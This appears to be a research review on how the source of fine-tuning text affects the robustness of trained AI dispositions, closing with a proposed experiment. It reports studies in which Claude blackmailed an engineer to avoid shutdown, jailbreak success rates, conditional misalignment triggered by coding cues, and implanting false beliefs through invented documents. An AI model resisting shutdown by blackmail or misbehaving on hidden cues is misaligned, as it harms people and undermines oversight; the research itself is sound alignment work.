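Foreign errors might instead have worked better because the training resembled the test more closely, rather than because they were far from the model's own output. Disowning an answer one would never give is like admitting a lie, and the tutor with a secret goal is also hiding something it knows. Disowning one's own error is more like correcting an honest mistake. All the results come from one closed model and largely from one random seed, so the first step would be to repeat them.

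### Better reasons in new situations

Anthropic's researchers also found that a model's own good behaviour made weak training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets:

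| Training data | Tokens | Unethical action |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Responses to similar scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written under an ethical system prompt | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set written under an ethical system prompt | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The formula for filtered samples suggests that the first dataset did so little because Claude would have written nearly all of it anyway. If Claude also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, the filter kept 78% of its responses, and these diverged from its usual output by −ln 0.78, or 0.25 nats for a whole response.

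For the next two datasets, the researchers had the model respond under a system prompt that described, for instance, a deep opposition to deception, then removed that prompt before training. These responses reasoned explicitly about ethics, whereas the earlier ones only passed up the chance to misbehave. The model was presumably also less likely to produce them without the system prompt.

After Claude wrote each response in the advice dataset, another instance rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without this rewrite, the rate of unethical action was 19%, so the rewrite accounted for almost the whole benefit. Claude wrote both versions, which rules out another model's style as the cause. But the rewrite changed the reasons in the response as well as its probability, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report the perplexity or KL divergence of either version,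 so the experiment can't show whether distance contributed.

The study provides more evidence about the distance between training and test situations. In the advice dataset, a user has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, while in the tests Claude has the dilemma and can act on it with software tools. Training on the advice dataset still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and it gave better results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. So training on scenarios close to a test can produce a good score without producing a disposition that transfers to other situations.

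In the appendix, the researchers describe also training the model on highly ethical responses that followed a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They say this reduced misbehaviour by more, but give no figures. The prompt made the desired response less expected, which reverses inoculation prompting, and the result suggests that some distance from the model's own output distribution may help a disposition take hold.

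Good behaviour can also transfer widely from on-policy training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its advantage averaged across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in programming.

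The trait-trained model did better partly because it was more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the requests that neither model refused.

Both models learned from their own samples, and no third model learned the same traits by SFT on text from elsewhere, so these results don't show that on-policy text transfers better than other text. The researchers ran a control on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations. Sampling from the current model was therefore not enough without a reward that favoured the traits.

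### Flattery and jailbreaks

A user can pressure a model by suggesting a wrong answer, or by wrapping a harmful request in a story so that the model no longer refuses it (a jailbreak). The model often behaves well when asked plainly. Consistency training takes the model's answer to the plain prompt and raises the probability of that answer under the prompt with the pressure added. The model wrote the target text, but the text is still off-policy because it was written for a different prompt. How far the target lies from the model's usual output under the pressured prompt depends on how much the pressure changes the model's answers.

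*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares training on fresh targets, which the model being trained had just written, with training on stale targets from older models. For sycophancy, the stale targets came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

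| Model | Before training | Stale targets | Fresh targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Fresh targets gave clearly more resistance in four of the five models, tied in the smallest, and gave higher accuracy in all five. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its answers were worse as well as less familiar, and either difference could have lowered resistance and accuracy.

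The jailbreak experiments narrowed the gap in ability by taking the stale refusals from the previous generation of the same model family. These are averages over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests. The first figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Before training | Stale targets | Fresh targets |
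|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 11 / 83 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 12 / 77 | 15 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 13 / 85 | 6 / 76 |

In every row, the targets that stopped more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the two kinds of target seem to have produced different degrees of caution rather than a more robust disposition. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older models may not have been outdated enough to do harm. They didn't measure perplexity, and they leave open whether staleness is a matter of ability or style.

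They also tried training the model's activations instead of its words, so that it would process a prompt containing pressure as it processes the plain version. This worked about as well against flattery as training on words, but stopped fewer jailbreaks. Two measures of distance can also change in opposite directions. When they trained Gemma 3 4B on words, it became more likely to give the same answer to both prompts, yet its activations for the two prompts moved further apart.

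*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) kept the source of the good behaviour fixed and varied when the model wrote the training text. In the SFT version, the model answered the plain prompts once, before training. In the on-policy version, the current model answered the version of the prompt that included the pressure at every training step. A frozen copy, given only the plain prompt, then scored each token of the answer, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between the current model's predictions and the frozen copy's.

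On average, the three models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. For jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, a much harsher test than a fixed list of attacks. The on-policy models withstood about 99% of these attacks. According to the abstract, the SFT models withstood 87%, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of harmful requests. SFT also lowered one mathematics score by 28 points, while on-policy training largely avoided such drops. The two methods minimise different loss functions, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole difference.

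Dispositions trained on-policy thus held up better under pressure here, but worse in the honesty experiment on GPT-4.1. The term means different things in the two studies. Han and colleagues sampled whole responses from the current model, while Chaurasia and colleagues used "on-policy" to describe the mistake, which was followed by the same confession in every training set.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already shows when asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues removed the prompts on which the model didn't behave well to begin with. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that the method can make existing misbehaviour worse.

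OpenAI's trait-trained model also resisted harmful instructions better than the comparison model did. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a medical adviser who gives inaccurate and overconfident guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trait-trained model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt that asked for careful advice helped both models equally, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

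### Beliefs that clash with what a model knows

The best evidence that some form of distance predicts robustness comes from teaching a model false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one false fact at a time. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used 24 facts of four kinds: events after the model's training data ended, false but conceivable earlier events, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and blatant errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

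Three tests then challenged the beliefs. In the first, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The second asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In the third, another model argued against the fact over four turns. The less outlandish beliefs mostly survived, and the model often argued back. The blatantly false ones gave way more easily. For example, the model would use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

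Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which facts would take hold. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the false and true options. This comparison explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of how plausible the facts sounded were less predictive.

This measure of plausibility scores the claim, whereas perplexity scores the text that conveys it. One improbable word, such as "cube" in a document about gravity, hardly affects the perplexity of a long text, and later mentions of the cube law add almost no surprisal because the document has already introduced it. Perplexity can therefore be low for a fluent document that makes an absurd claim and high for a clumsy document that makes a believable one. Comparing the true and false options cancels any surprisal they share.

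The document properties that should most affect perplexity had little effect on whether the model believed the claims. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference. Variety did matter, since a model trained on paraphrases of one text instead of many kinds of document still repeated the fact when asked but applied it less in related tasks.

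The prediction rests on only 24 facts, and the model already leaned towards some of them before training, so training explains only part of the apparent success. Distance also trades off against the amount of training. Blatant facts needed more documents, and belief in them fell when the researchers repeated a small set instead of using new ones. For one such fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%, with the same number of training steps.

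For a disposition, the nearest equivalent to a claim's plausibility is $p(A)$ in the minimum distance formula, the probability that the model already behaves as desired. A model that admits half of its mistakes would correspond to a believable claim, and one that admits a mistake once in a million replies would correspond to a blatantly false one. If dispositions work like facts, the honesty that the second model learns from training would be more brittle, however the training text is worded. Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and they say their results may not extend to values.

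### After further training

Whether a disposition survives further training is the least studied of the three questions, and the answer is hard to guess. Familiar targets tend to change a model less, which could leave less for later training to undo, but could also make the change easier to reverse. The students that lost mathematical ability when trained on another model's style regained most of it when trained on a few of their old replies, so some effects of fine-tuning are easy to reverse.

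Kutasov and colleagues followed several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Some had first learned from documents about the constitution, and some of those had also trained further on high-quality chats. The versions trained on the documents behaved better than the plain version at the start and remained better to the end. But the reinforcement learning consisted of harmlessness exercises, which trained every version toward the behavior the developers wanted, so it did not test whether the disposition survives training for an unrelated or opposite purpose.

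Jagadeesh and colleagues did try the opposite purpose, by fine-tuning their trait-trained model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside those of a model that had no reinforcement learning at all:

| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
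| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the bad advice, but the harm spread much less beyond medicine in the trait-trained one. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the model that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so, as they acknowledge, any long course of reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

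A disposition can also persist without showing up on standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code and then trained on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the mix, misalignment was close to zero on ordinary questions but rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings.

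GPT-4.1 wrote all the harmless replies, because the researchers expected a model's own text to work better. The results don't support this, since GPT-4.1 misbehaved more than GPT-4o, which had not written them, but comparing two different models is weak evidence. Tests of whether a good disposition has survived also need to include prompts unlike its training data, because it might also persist only in prompts that resemble that data.

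### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have correlated the perplexity or KL divergence of training text with how long a wanted disposition lasts. *Conditional misalignment* comes closest, but it studies an unwanted disposition. It compares models trained with inoculation prompts on five versions of a dataset, ranging from text close to the model's own output to text far from it. Models trained on data with higher average surprisal misbehaved more when given cues from training. Training on the model's own text reduced this misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

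This result agrees with the honesty experiment. Unfamiliar text made confession spread further in one study and misbehaviour spread further in the other. Perhaps text far from a model's own output changes the model more broadly, whether the change is good or bad. But neither study separates the effect of distance from the effect of the text's content.

An experiment that did so would keep the content the same, vary the distance, and run all three tests. It could work like this, with the habit of admitting mistakes as the disposition:

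1. Choose an open model and 2,000 conversations in which it has made a mistake. For each one, fix what the target must convey: the mistake, the correct answer and no excuses.
2. Have one other model write 50 versions of each target. Discard those that differ in content or length, and sort the rest by their surprisal under the starting model. The least, middle and most surprising versions form three training sets with the same writer.
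3. Add the starting model's own filtered replies and a set by human writers, held to the same content.
4. Train again on the middle set, once under a prompt that makes admissions more expected and once under a prompt that makes them less expected. This changes the distance without changing the text.

To describe the sets, the researchers would need their average surprisal, the model's expected surprisal at the same positions, and the surprisal of the token where an admission departs from what the model would have said.

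A fair comparison also depends on how long training lasts. A model may need more training on unfamiliar text, and a model that shows a trait more often in training situations tends to show it more often elsewhere. The researchers could train every version until it admits 80% of its mistakes in new conversations of the same kind, then compare the versions again after equal numbers of steps. They should choose the learning rate separately for each training set, since a high one can exaggerate the harm from unfamiliar text.

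The transfer test would run the tuned models as agents that sometimes delete the wrong file or miss a deadline. The pressure test would use system prompts that demand a confident tone or tell the model to hide its errors, along with an attacker trained against each model to find weaknesses. The further-training test would train every model on the same customer service chats and, in a separate run, on replies that defend mistakes, and would count the steps until half of the gain is gone. All versions would also answer factual questions before and after, because GPT-4.1's most robust honesty came with a 48% error rate.

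The five sets and two changed prompts give seven conditions. With five random seeds and two starting models, that makes 70 training runs, each followed by two more, which is affordable with models of around 8 billion parameters. If distance itself matters, results should change steadily across the three sets by the same writer, and the changed prompts should shift them in the same direction. If results change only with the writer, style is the better explanation. If they barely change, developers could choose whichever wording causes the least forgetting without making the disposition less robust.
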